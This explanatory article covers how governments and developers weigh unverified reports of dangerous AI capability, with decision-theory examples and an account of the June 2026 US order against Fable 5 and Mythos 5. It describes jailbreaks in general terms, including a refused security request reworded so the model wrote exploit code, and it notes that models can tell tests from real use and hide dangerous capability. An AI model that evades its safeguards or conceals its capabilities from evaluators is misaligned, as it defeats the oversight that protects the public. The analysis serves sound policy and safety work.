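# Acting on unverified reports of dangerous AI capability under emergency authority

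## Capability alarms, verification and emergency authority

A capability alarm is a report that an artificial intelligence model can do something dangerous, or that users can bypass its safeguards and make it do so. Such reports usually arrive before anyone has confirmed them. Officials in a government or staff at the company that built the model must then choose between acting at once and waiting for verification, which means reproducing the result and establishing whether it adds danger beyond what other available tools already allow. To act at once, they need emergency authority, a legal or internal power to act without the notice, hearing or review that normally comes first. The US government used such a power in June 2026, when it restricted two models made by Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a day after officials heard of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards.

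The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, calls the general problem the "evidence dilemma". Officials may impose useless or harmful measures if they act early, but they may leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence.

### Frontier models, safeguards and jailbreaks

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. It can write prose, produce working software and answer technical questions. Many developers keep the model on servers they control and sell access through a website or a programming interface. Others publish the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, so anyone can download and run a copy.

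Much of what makes these models useful also makes them risky. Finding a flaw in software, for example, helps people repair it but also helps them attack it. Developers therefore add several layers of safeguards, so that one can catch what another misses. For Fable 5, Anthropic lists training the model to decline dangerous requests, controls on who has access, later analysis of how people used it, and classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block those that look harmful. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has heavier safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 went to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

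Classifiers block some harmless requests and miss some harmful ones. To miss fewer harmful ones, Anthropic sets its classifiers to block a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A user who gets past a classifier may therefore have only received help with ordinary work that Anthropic had blocked as a precaution.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole class. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds a minor kind, which reaches only into the safety margin, and concedes that probably no developer can make a model immune to every jailbreak. Independent evidence for this comes from a late-2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which found that sophisticated attackers could still bypass safeguards about half the time when they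 had ten attempts. A report that someone has jailbroken a frontier model is therefore unsurprising, and its importance depends on what the jailbreak unlocked.

### Where alarms come from

A developer's own testers have the most access to a model, since they can study it with its safeguards off and read the usage logs. But they work for the company with the most to lose, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers have incentives to withhold important information and to put speed ahead of risk management. A developer's warning about its own product is ordinarily more believable because it goes against the company's commercial interest. Even so, David Sacks, then the White House's lead on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Herrera and Nolan, 2026, *The week that changed AI*). A developer's assurance that its model is safe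 deserves more caution than a warning, partly because the developer has a commercial interest in giving it and partly because models have become better at telling a test from real use, so a dangerous capability can stay hidden until after release.

Outside researchers mostly have the same access as any customer. Their findings are useful because a malicious customer could do anything they can. But they cannot see whether the developer's monitoring flagged them, and spectacular claims help their reputations. Shortly after Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June 2026, a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have obtained harmful cybersecurity and chemistry material from it. Anthropic, which also had a stake in the dispute, replied that the posted examples did not prove a real jailbreak, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged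 Bypass*.

Customers, partners and competitors tend to have better access but more mixed motives. Amazon, whose researchers found the bypass behind the June order, had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, offered Anthropic's models through its cloud service and belonged to Glasswing. It stood to lose if Anthropic's main product went offline, which is a reason to think its report was sincere. Amazon also told Anthropic first. According to Herrera and Nolan, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and told the treasury secretary that the cyber capabilities of every leading model worried him. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether Amazon had run the tests on its own initiative or at the White House's request. Axios' *How Amazon and the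 White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies also called officials. Their calls independently confirm the finding only if each company did its own testing, and Axios did not report that they had.

Intelligence agencies can test a model against targets that nobody else may touch, but they can rarely publish the results. Accounts of the tests spread by word of mouth instead, and the test conditions get left out. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), General Joshua Rudd, had described Mythos breaking into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* traces how The Economist quoted the remark and social media users then turned it into a confirmed breach. There was no breach; the agency's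 own analysts had attacked its networks as an exercise, starting from inside systems with no connection to the internet. Officials quoted in *The Once and Future Fable 4* thought an adversary was extremely unlikely to reproduce that set-up, but they also described analysts stunned by how well the model did. The exercise was therefore evidence of some capability, though less than the headline suggested. Agencies can also have policy positions of their own, and the NSA was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched.

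Leaks are the least reliable source, but they can still be important because an insider may know things that no outsider could find out. The public usually gets only a fragment, without the test conditions, from someone nobody can question. Pliny also published what he described as Fable 5's internal instructions, and Anthropic did not confirm that they were authentic. Even a genuine copy would have proved little, since Anthropic publishes such instructions itself.

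### Verification

Someone who has the exact prompts, model version and settings can rerun a reported jailbreak in hours. Judging whether the rerun worked takes more care. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) examined an attack that consisted only of asking the same question several times. The attack seemed to succeed on 100% of harmful requests when the check looked only for refusal phrases. The rate fell to 50% when another AI model graded the content of the answers, and to 42% in an informal reading by hand.

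Checking whether the result holds beyond one example takes longer, days at least. A demonstration may depend on a lucky choice of target or wording, or it may understate the problem. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) tested two families of attack on three models and found that the best single version of an attack had a success rate 18 to 33 percentage points below that of all the tested versions combined. The search for a universal jailbreak has no natural end. Three weeks after launch, Anthropic could report only that nobody had found one for Fable 5 so far.

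Added capability is what a model lets a user do beyond what other available models and tools allow. A quick check is to give other models the same task, which takes hours or days. A fuller answer requires an uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who have, say, only an internet connection, and takes weeks or more. The answer can also change as other tools improve. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have helped attackers greatly, but finding it today adds nothing because every scanner already detects it.

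In the June dispute, Anthropic judged added capability by comparing the model's output with what other models could produce. It told officials on the day of the order that other models could do the same, and eighteen days later it published tests in which several weaker models found the same flaws. An administration official told Axios that other models posed no national security threat because they did not pass the bar that Mythos had set. On that view, the relevant capability is that of the model behind the safeguards, and a small gap in the safeguards matters because a wider one might follow. Both positions can be true. Rerunning Amazon's prompts on weaker models tests Anthropic's claim but does not settle the government's concern.

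Establishing whether the result could cause harm outside a test takes the longest. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, wrote that the researchers had used code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws planted on purpose (quoted in Willison, 2026). Success on such code is little evidence either way about whether the model would find unknown flaws in a bank's live systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict real-world risk. Closing that gap for a particular alarm takes weeks of work on realistic targets, and for some alarms the question is never clearly settled.

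After a day, a decision-maker can expect to know whether the result is real and to have a rough idea of whether other tools match it. An interim measure is a restriction that lasts only while the slower work continues.

Until that work is done, the alarm is unverified, meaning the evidence has not yet established whether it is true. A developer's denial does not make an alarm false. Pliny's claim was disputed, and separately, it was unverified. The story of an outside break-in at the NSA, by contrast, was false. An alarm can also be verified but minor, which is how Anthropic describes Amazon's finding. The bypass worked, but the company says it exposed only routine defensive work. Officials disagreed at the time and cited an NSA review of Amazon's findings as "proof", according to The AI Daily Brief.

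Here, a false positive means urgent action on an alarm that turns out not to show a serious danger, even if the person who raised it was accurate in every detail. Engineers also use the term for a harmless request that a classifier blocks. A false negative is a failure to act in time on an alarm that was right. People can apply either label only afterwards, and neither shows that the decision was bad given what people knew at the time.

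### The range of measures

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) is an early catalogue of what a developer can do about a model already in use, from blocking individual users to destroying the model. The range below adds private notice at one end and the recall of published weights at the other.

| Measure | What it involves | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Private notice | The finder tells the developer, and perhaps officials, but not the public | Nothing changes until the developer acts |
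| Closer monitoring | The developer watches for the reported technique and bans abusers | It catches misuse only once it has begun |
| Tighter safeguards | Stricter classifiers, output filters, fewer features | More harmless work gets blocked |
| Limited access | Approved users only, or caps on how much anyone can use | The developer must know who its users are |
| Suspension | Nobody can use the model | Products and services built on it stop working |
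| Recall of released weights | Retrieving or deleting every copy | Usually impossible |

Changing the safeguards will often be the mildest measure that the evidence justifies. Each measure has its own action threshold, the probability that an alarm is right above which the measure is expected to do more good than harm. This threshold is lower for a stricter classifier than for a shutdown, because a stricter classifier is far less disruptive. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a deliberately broad biology classifier, then spent several weeks rewriting its rules to let harmless work through. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that holding the model back until the classifier was ready would have taken weeks or months. The company also responded to Amazon's report with a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also interrupted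 ordinary coding more often.

An order to restrict some users' access can lead to a suspension for everyone, even if the order doesn't require one. The June order restricted access by foreign nationals. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users.

Suspension has precedents. Nuclear reactors, stock exchanges and lifts all have emergency stops. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that almost nobody depended on either by then. They warn that switching off a model that hospitals or utilities depend on could itself cause deaths. Suspension can also hinder verification. The June order cut off Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the leading bodies that test such models, and a US official said that the NSA's own test teams had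 lost access to Mythos as well.

Developers and governments have different authority to take these steps. A developer can take any step short of recall on its own servers, and O'Brien and colleagues urge companies to settle in advance who decides and what triggers a decision. A government has to persuade or compel the developer. If it has no standing procedure for compelling developers, officials may write an ad hoc directive, which is an order for one occasion and one addressee. The directive may or may not include an expiry clause, which ends it on a set date unless someone renews it.

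None of this works on a model whose weights are already public. A government can punish the publisher and stop large companies from hosting the model, but it cannot retrieve the copies people have downloaded. In late 2025, open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by less than a year. If that gap holds, even a successful restriction on a closed model will only delay public access to a comparable one by months.

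## Weighing a false alarm against a missed danger

Restricting a model before anyone has checked an alarm can prevent harm during the check, but it causes needless disruption if the alarm is false. How much disruption officials should risk depends on how likely the alarm is to be right, how much harm could happen during the check, and how much of that harm the restriction would prevent. The last factor is easier to forget. Doctors make a similar judgement when they treat a patient before the test results come back. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which doctors may treat even when it is not very probable because it can kill quickly, with a suspicious patch on the lung, where they want near certainty before they start chemotherapy.

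### The decision rule

Weather forecasters have long used a simple formula for such choices. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) illustrates it with Aesop's fable about a shepherd boy whose neighbours stop believing his warnings. Running to the flock costs the villagers C, mostly in lost working time, whether or not there is a wolf. Staying at home costs nothing if there is no wolf, and L, the value of the lost sheep, if there is. When the probability of a wolf is p, staying at home costs p × L on average, so the villagers should run whenever p is greater than C/L. With an hour's work by six villagers valued at $60 and three sheep at $600, the threshold is 10%. A boy who shouts whenever he sees a 10% chance of a wolf will give good advice even though he is wrong about nine times in ten.

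The fable needs two changes before it fits a capability alarm. The villagers save every sheep if they run, whereas a restriction on a model usually stops only part of the harm. And the officials' choice covers only the period of verification, because once they know whether the alarm is right they can choose again. They should therefore act if

p × L × e > C

where p is the probability that the alarm is right, L is the expected loss during verification if it is, e is the share of that loss that the measure would prevent, and C is the cost of the measure. Dividing both sides by L × e gives the action threshold:

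p > C / (L × e)

L, the cost of a false negative, covers harm that happens during the check and any later harm set in motion during the check that nobody could stop afterwards. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that this cost often multiplies with delay, because some harms spread exponentially, while the cost of early intervention often only adds up. Its example of early intervention is a demand for extra guardrails after interim test results. The contrast is less convincing for a suspension, since the failure of a widely used service can also spread from one business to the next.

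C is the cost of acting, which brings no benefit when the alarm is false. It includes the developer's lost sales and customers' lost work. People who use the model to find and repair software flaws also have to stop, while attackers with other tools carry on. An emergency measure can also cause physical harm, as the 1976 US swine flu vaccination programme did. Much of the burden tends to fall on people who were never in danger. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent an average of 234 million hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, at a cost of $2.7bn a year. At the time, forecasters issued warnings for whole counties, which are much larger than the area a tornado covers. Warnings drawn around the storm cost less, and narrow restrictions on an AI model have the same advantage.

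Judges use a similar rule when they decide whether to issue a preliminary injunction, an order that holds until trial. In *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, Posner (1986) wrote that a judge with an incomplete record should choose the course that minimises the expected harm from a mistake. The judge grants the order if the harm to the plaintiff from a wrong refusal, multiplied by the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, exceeds the harm to the defendant from a wrong order, multiplied by the probability that the plaintiff will lose. Harm to third parties can go on either side, which would matter for a model with millions of users. The main difference is that Posner counts the harm to the defendant only when the order turns out to be a mistake, whereas the rule above counts C either way. When C is small compared with the harm at stake, the two rules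 give almost the same threshold. Posner offered the formula as an aid to thinking and warned against treating it as a "quantitative straitjacket", since judges can rarely put numbers on these harms.

### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. Someone reports a jailbreak that would let users attack important computer systems. Checking the report will take ten days, and if it is true, attackers will do $10bn of damage in that time unless officials act. They can suspend the model, which costs $500m and prevents 80% of the damage. Or they can impose a narrow restriction, such as turning off the affected features for unvetted users, which costs $50m and prevents 50%.

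The threshold for suspension is $500m divided by $8bn, or 6.25%. For the narrow restriction it is $50m divided by $5bn, or 1%. Suspension costs $450m more than the restriction and prevents $3bn more damage if the alarm is right, so p must be above 15%, not just 6.25%, for suspension to be the better choice.

To estimate p, the officials start with how often such dangers are real before any report comes in. Suppose they put this at 1%. They also judge that a report like this one would appear in 80% of cases where the danger is real and in 10% of cases where it is not. Out of 1,000 cases, the danger is real in 10, which produce 8 reports, and not real in 990, which produce 99. So 8 of the 107 reports are right, and p is about 7.5%.

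| Choice | Cost of the measure | Expected damage at p = 7.5% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | $0 | $750m | $750m |
| Narrow restriction | $50m | $375m | $425m |
| Full suspension | $500m | $150m | $650m |

Both measures are better than waiting, and the narrow one is far better than suspension. If officials had compared suspension only with doing nothing, they would have suspended the model and wasted $225m on average.

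The starting figure of 1% is the least well-supported number here, and the decision depends heavily on it. If the officials had started from 0.1%, p would be about 0.8% and neither measure would be worthwhile. Starting from 5% would make p about 30% and suspension the best choice. Reasonable people could choose any of these figures for a new kind of model, so the rule will not settle an argument between them, but it does help them see that they disagree about the starting figure.

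A second, independent report can also change the answer. If another team tested the model separately and was as reliable as the first, its report would raise p from 7.5% to about 39%, enough to justify suspension. A report from someone who had only heard about the first one would leave p unchanged.

Suppose that rival models offer the same capability. Attackers who lose access to one model can switch to another, so suspension might prevent only 10% of the damage, which raises its threshold to 50%. If the narrow restriction loses effectiveness in the same proportion, its threshold rises to 8%. Officials who see a 7.5% chance that the alarm is right should then leave the model alone, even though the alarm is as likely to be right as before and the damage would be just as bad. They should therefore ask on the first day how much capability the model adds beyond its rivals, even though a full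 answer takes weeks.

Checking the report faster saves more than any of these choices. If the damage and the costs build up evenly, a check that takes one day instead of ten cuts both to a tenth. The thresholds do not change, but the expected total under the narrow restriction falls from $425m to about $42m. That saves over $380m, compared with the $325m officials save by choosing the restriction over waiting. A government that expects more alarms like this one should be willing to spend heavily in advance on people and equipment that can check them quickly.

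In practice, some of a suspension's cost is immediate, because customers who switch to a competitor in the first few hours may never return. If $200m of the $500m is immediate, a one-day suspension still costs $230m, and its threshold rises to almost 29%. The case for shutting a model down during a check is therefore weaker when the check is quick.

Doctors also use a lower threshold to decide whether a suspicion is worth investigating at all. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes the scheme, which dates from 1980. Doctors do nothing below the "test threshold", treat without testing above the "treatment threshold", and test in between. For AI alarms, the test threshold is very low. A quick check that costs $1m and would let officials prevent $5bn of damage is worth the money if the report has more than about a 0.02% chance of being true. It is therefore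 worth rerunning the prompts in almost any report that includes them.

### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

The example treats all losses as money, but some choices close off later ones. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examines this problem for developing wild land. An owner who preserves a valley this year can still build on it next year, but building on it is irreversible. If the owner might learn more about the valley's worth in the meantime, preserving it has an extra value that an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits misses. Economists call this quasi-option value, and the OECD lists uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more as its conditions.

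Publishing a model's weights fits those conditions well. Suppose, again with invented figures, that publication would bring $1bn in benefits, and that an unverified alarm has a 7.5% chance of being right, in which case publication would also cause $10bn of damage. Publishing at once is worth $250m on average, so a simple calculation favours it. A developer who waits for the check, and publishes only if the alarm turns out to be wrong, can expect $925m. The difference of $675m is the quasi-option value, which excludes the cost of delay. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes this value of learning from the net value of postponing a decision, which another branch of the literature uses. If the delay costs $100m, the value of learning is still $675m, but the net gain from waiting is $575m.

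The idea is harder to apply to a model that is already in use, because officials can either wait to restrict the model or restrict it and wait to restore access. Economists who study pollution face the same difficulty, since emissions may do permanent damage but money spent on cleaner factories can't be recovered either. The theft of data and the copying of attack tools can't be undone, and neither can the bankruptcy of a small company that built its product on the model or the loss of a researcher's time-critical experiment. Neither side can cite option value in its favor without showing that the error it would rather risk is easier to undo. An interim measure with an expiry clause has an advantage because it is easier to undo, provided that officials let it expire.

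Exponential growth is a strong reason to act immediately only when the harm will soon be beyond anyone's control. Suppose the damage in the earlier example still totals $10bn, but the daily amount doubles instead of staying the same. The first day then brings only about $10m of damage, and the tenth about $5bn. Officials who can finish checking within a day, and can still stop the damage afterwards, lose very little by waiting. But if the first attacker releases a self-spreading program that no longer needs the model, later action against the model achieves nothing, and the whole $10bn depends on what officials do on the first day.

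Ten days is also too short a timescale for some dangers. The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* discusses the possibility of humans losing control of AI systems. Experts dispute how likely this is and when it might happen, but if the risk is substantial, the technical work to deal with it would need to start long before the evidence is clear. The decision rule can help officials choose an interim measure while they check a particular report, but it is much less useful for deciding how many years of research to fund.

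### The precautionary principle and very large losses

Some people would prefer a rule that does not depend on shaky estimates of p, usually the precautionary principle from environmental law. In its weak version, set out in the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The decision rule is fully consistent with that, since it can justify action at a probability of 1%. The 1998 Wingspread statement is much stronger. Around 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists drew it up, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. They called for precautionary measures whenever an activity raises threats of harm, even if nobody has established cause and effect, and they placed the burden of proof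 on whoever wants to continue it.

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) objected that the strong version of the principle "leads in no direction at all". Every option, including inaction, creates some risk, so a principle that forbids risky steps forbids every option. For example, leaving on an AI model that finds software flaws might help an attacker, but switching it off might leave a hospital with a flaw that the model would have found that week. Under the Wingspread wording, the developer would have to prove that keeping the model running is safe, and the government would have to prove the same about shutting it down.

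The principle still feels helpful, which Sunstein traces to habits of mind. People pay more attention to losses than to gains they might have had, and more attention to dangers they can easily picture. They also tend to think about how bad an outcome would be without considering how likely it is, which Sunstein calls probability neglect. A demonstration of a chatbot writing an attack program encourages all three habits. No similar demonstration can show the flaws that defenders failed to repair because they had lost their tool.

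Sunstein acknowledges that governments have often acted too slowly, citing case studies of asbestos and other pollutants. His later paper, *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), proposes two narrower principles. When a harm is irreversible and regulators lack information about its size and likelihood, they should spend money now to keep the option of preventing it later. When a catastrophe is possible, they should take special precautions against the worst case. Officials can build the second principle into the decision rule by giving extra weight to losses from which a society might not recover. If they count such a loss as three times its money value, the threshold for suspension in the worked example falls from 6.25% to about 2%. The extra weight seems defensible, because a disaster that destroys a country's banking system is worse than a thousand separate frauds that add up to the same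 sum.

When the possible loss is enormous and its probability tiny, anyone can trigger the rule by claiming a bigger loss. Suppose someone reports a one in 10,000 chance that a jailbreak will lead to $10 trillion of damage while officials check the report, and that suspension would prevent 80% of it. The expected benefit is $800m, so the rule favours a suspension that costs $500m. If officials had judged the probability too low to justify that, the caller could have claimed $100 trillion instead.

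The best protection is to remember that p is the probability of the whole scenario, including the size of the disaster. A report that a model can write a working attack program may be quite likely to be true, but it is far less likely that somebody will use the program within ten days and destroy a large part of the world economy. Each extra step should lower p. Officials should also ask how much the measure would help against the catastrophe itself, since an attacker capable of causing it may well have other tools.

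Even then, nobody can reliably tell a probability of one in 10,000 from one in a million. In the $10 trillion example, the smaller figure would reduce the expected benefit of suspension from $800m to $8m, far below its cost. When estimates that people can honestly defend lead to such different answers, the calculation cannot justify a drastic step. It can still justify a quick check, which costs very little, and perhaps a cheap restriction until the check is done.

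### Tips from interested parties

The estimate of p also depends on who makes the report, so the same report can justify different measures when it comes from different sources. In the worked example, a report would appear in 10% of the cases where there was no real danger. Suppose the source is a competitor who would profit from a shutdown, and officials think it would make such a report in 40% of those cases. Then p falls from 7.5% to about 2%, and the narrow restriction is still worthwhile but suspension is not. If the developer reports the problem itself, against its own commercial interest, officials might put that rate at 1%, and p rises to about 45%. These figures are invented too.

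A caller with a stake in the outcome may still be right. Competitors have good reasons to test each other's products and the skill to do it well. Officials should discount the part of the report that they have to take on trust. If the caller hands over the exact prompts and the government's own testers get the same result, officials can accept that result whatever the caller's motives. The motives still matter in judging the caller's claim about how dangerous the result is, because testers cannot settle that quickly.

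Courts have another protection against self-serving requests. A company that wants a preliminary injunction must post a bond, which the other side can claim against if the order turns out to be wrong. In the stapler case, the distributor posted $5m. Posner noted that the bond only caps the damages, which the other side still has to prove. A company that reports a rival's model to a government usually puts no money at risk. Requiring a bond from everyone would be a mistake, because it would silence independent researchers who have found a real danger but can't afford a bond. But officials could reasonably ask a large company to declare its financial interests and sign its name to the evidence before they act on its report.

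Self-interest can also motivate resistance to precaution. Sunstein accuses European farmers of invoking precaution to keep out American competitors, but *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes how industries, including tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, have delayed regulation by demanding more evidence. An AI developer has an obvious reason to call for further study of an alarm about its own model, and it often controls the logs and test results that the study would need. Casper and colleagues conclude that the first aim of regulation should be to make evidence about AI risks easier to find. That would shorten the check in the decision rule, benefiting honest developers as well as officials.

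### Whether false alarms weaken later responses

Each false alarm may also make people take the next alarm less seriously. If so, officials should add that harm to C and act a little less readily. In Roulston and Smith's model of weather warnings, fewer people obey warnings as the forecaster lowers the threshold for issuing them. When protective action costs 1% of the possible loss, the ordinary threshold would be 1%, but if the public is slightly intolerant of false alarms, the best threshold can rise to about 30%. Using the higher threshold cuts total costs by more than half.

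That result comes from a case where forecasters can often be highly confident. When confident forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold saves less than 5%, because people then ignore everything except near certainties, which are rare. Alarms about dangerous AI capabilities probably resemble this second case. Roulston and Smith also admit that nobody knows much about how people's willingness to respond actually changes with the number of false alarms, so using the model requires evidence from other sources.

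Most of that evidence comes from tornadoes, since about three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties between 1986 and 2004 in places with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado followed). Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths from a tornado were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher, other things being equal. False alarms affected casualties about as much as the length of advance warning did, so forecasters could not reduce casualties simply by warning more or less often.

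Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed people within a month of a warning in their area about what they had done in response, which casualty figures do not show. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have done anything to protect themselves. Their odds of doing so were roughly 18% lower for every ten-percentage-point increase in the ratio. Yet the same people had little idea how common false alarms were. Nearly two-thirds put the frequency at one or two on a scale of ten, and the true ratio in their county did not predict their answer after adjusting for other factors. It is hard to see how people could grow tired of false alarms they had not noticed. Trainor and colleagues urged significant caution about their result and pointed out that most earlier research on hurricanes, floods and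 tornadoes had found no such effect.

A larger study later did not find this effect. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States and found that the actual false-alarm ratio in a person's county did not predict whether that person took protective action. People who believed that false alarms were common were more likely to act. However, the survey may not show what reliable warnings would achieve, because so few participants lived in places that had them. The average false-alarm ratio in these counties was about 87%, and nearly a third of the participants lived where every recent warning had been false.

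Neither experiments nor reviews have settled whether false alarms make people less responsive to warnings. PreventionWeb reports that researchers at the University of Washington found that false alarms made people less willing to follow weather warnings. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) states that warnings about hazards with many false alarms become less effective over time. But Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) says that false alarms generally do not reduce people's response, as long as they understand the basis for the warning. False alarms probably reduce response in some settings, though by less than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests, and there seems to be no reliable estimate of the size of the effect yet.

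A company that receives a government order is also in a very different position from a family deciding whether to shelter from a tornado, because the company has to obey whether or not it believes the alarm, as Anthropic did when it took Fable 5 offline. If false alarms do damage here, they are more likely to do so by influencing people who have a choice, such as a researcher deciding whether to report the next jailbreak, or an official who was wrong last time and now wants to be certain before acting. The tornado studies did not measure anything like this. They are a reason to count a false alarm as somewhat more harmful, but they give little reason to ignore an alarm that otherwise meets the threshold for action.

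Research on false alarms supports explaining the decision. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning about something that then failed to happen, and 35% described a warning given without good reason. A government that publishes its evidence and reasoning gives people a chance to see its mistakes as reasonable. Publishing is difficult when the evidence is classified or would teach others how to repeat the jailbreak, but officials can usually say how confident they were, what they had checked and when they would review the decision.

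## The June 2026 US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US order of June 2026 kept Fable 5 offline for more than eighteen days. Much of the evidence comes from unnamed people on Anthropic's side or the government's, and neither side was neutral. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares and needed its best product back on sale. Officials were defending what Fortune described as the first use of export controls to halt access to an AI model already in wide public use.

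### Earlier disputes

Anthropic and the Trump administration had been in open conflict since February. The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When the talks failed, the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and labelled the company a supply chain risk, which shut it out of military work. Anthropic sued. But the break was never complete. According to Breaking Defense's *How the Commerce crackdown on Anthropic could impact the Pentagon* (2026), agencies had six months to phase the products out, and the NSA reportedly began using Mythos during that time.

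The second dispute was over who could use Mythos. Anthropic released the first version in April to a dozen American technology and finance companies, and then to about 40 more in consultation with security agencies. Some weeks before Fable 5 came out, it gave officials a list of 111 more organisations, many of them abroad, which the administration approved. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 others. Herrera and Nolan take that last detail from the Washington Post, which reported that the longer list had damaged the security agencies' trust in the company. Gizmodo noted that the Post belongs to Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman.

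One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. Some press accounts named SK Telecom, which said the suspicion had no basis. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) gives the White House's account, in which officials threatened Anthropic with export controls over this access a couple of weeks before the June order. A source close to Anthropic said the company had cut off the customer without any such threat. If the White House's account is right, officials had considered export controls for a different reason before anyone at Amazon tested Fable 5.

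On 2 June the president signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily submit their most advanced models for government testing before release. Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports, citing several sources, that the government had made clear to Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test case. Officials later complained that Anthropic had failed to honour the order. But Anthropic released the model before the review process was in place, as The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* notes, so it is hard to say what honouring the order would have involved. Anthropic says it had explicit approval to release Fable 5. A source close to the company told Axios only that Anthropic had informed the government about the launch several times and nobody had objected.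 On either account, officials knew about the launch in advance.

### From release to shutdown

Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic said at launch that someone would probably find one eventually.

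Amazon's researchers found a bypass within two days. Fable 5 refused a request for security work on some code, then did similar work when they reworded the request. It identified several flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon told Anthropic, so at least one team there knew about the finding before the government acted.

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the finding to White House officials and then to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy reportedly raised it by chance, but an unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If so, officials were already looking for problems. Axios reported that Amazon also shared a written report that night. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, called a meeting of senior White House officials.

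At least five other companies called officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning. Fox Business said that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Fox Business does not name the five or describe their tests, and Anthropic said it understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak. It is therefore unclear whether the companies made six independent discoveries, which would be strong evidence.

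Officials did not say what the NSA had tested in the review they cited as proof. flyingpenguin's *Amazon Told the White House to Kill Anthropic Fable Model*, a hostile account on a security blog, criticizes the administration for declining to describe its proof. If the review began after Jassy's calls and ended before the order, it took a day at most, probably too little time to find out how far the bypass reaches. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one, according to S&P Global (2026).

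On Friday 12 June officials told Anthropic to take the models down. An Anthropic source told Axios that officials called at 1 p.m. Washington time, gave the company 90 minutes and mentioned a "national security threat" without explaining it. Both models were still online at 2.30 p.m., when that deadline would have passed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls that the bypass was narrow and that other models could do the same things. Bessent told Amodei he was making a bad decision.

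Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5.21 p.m. The Decoder puts the 90-minute deadline after the letter. This is probably a mistake, because The Decoder draws on reporting by Axios, which puts the deadline before the letter, as do Herrera and Nolan.

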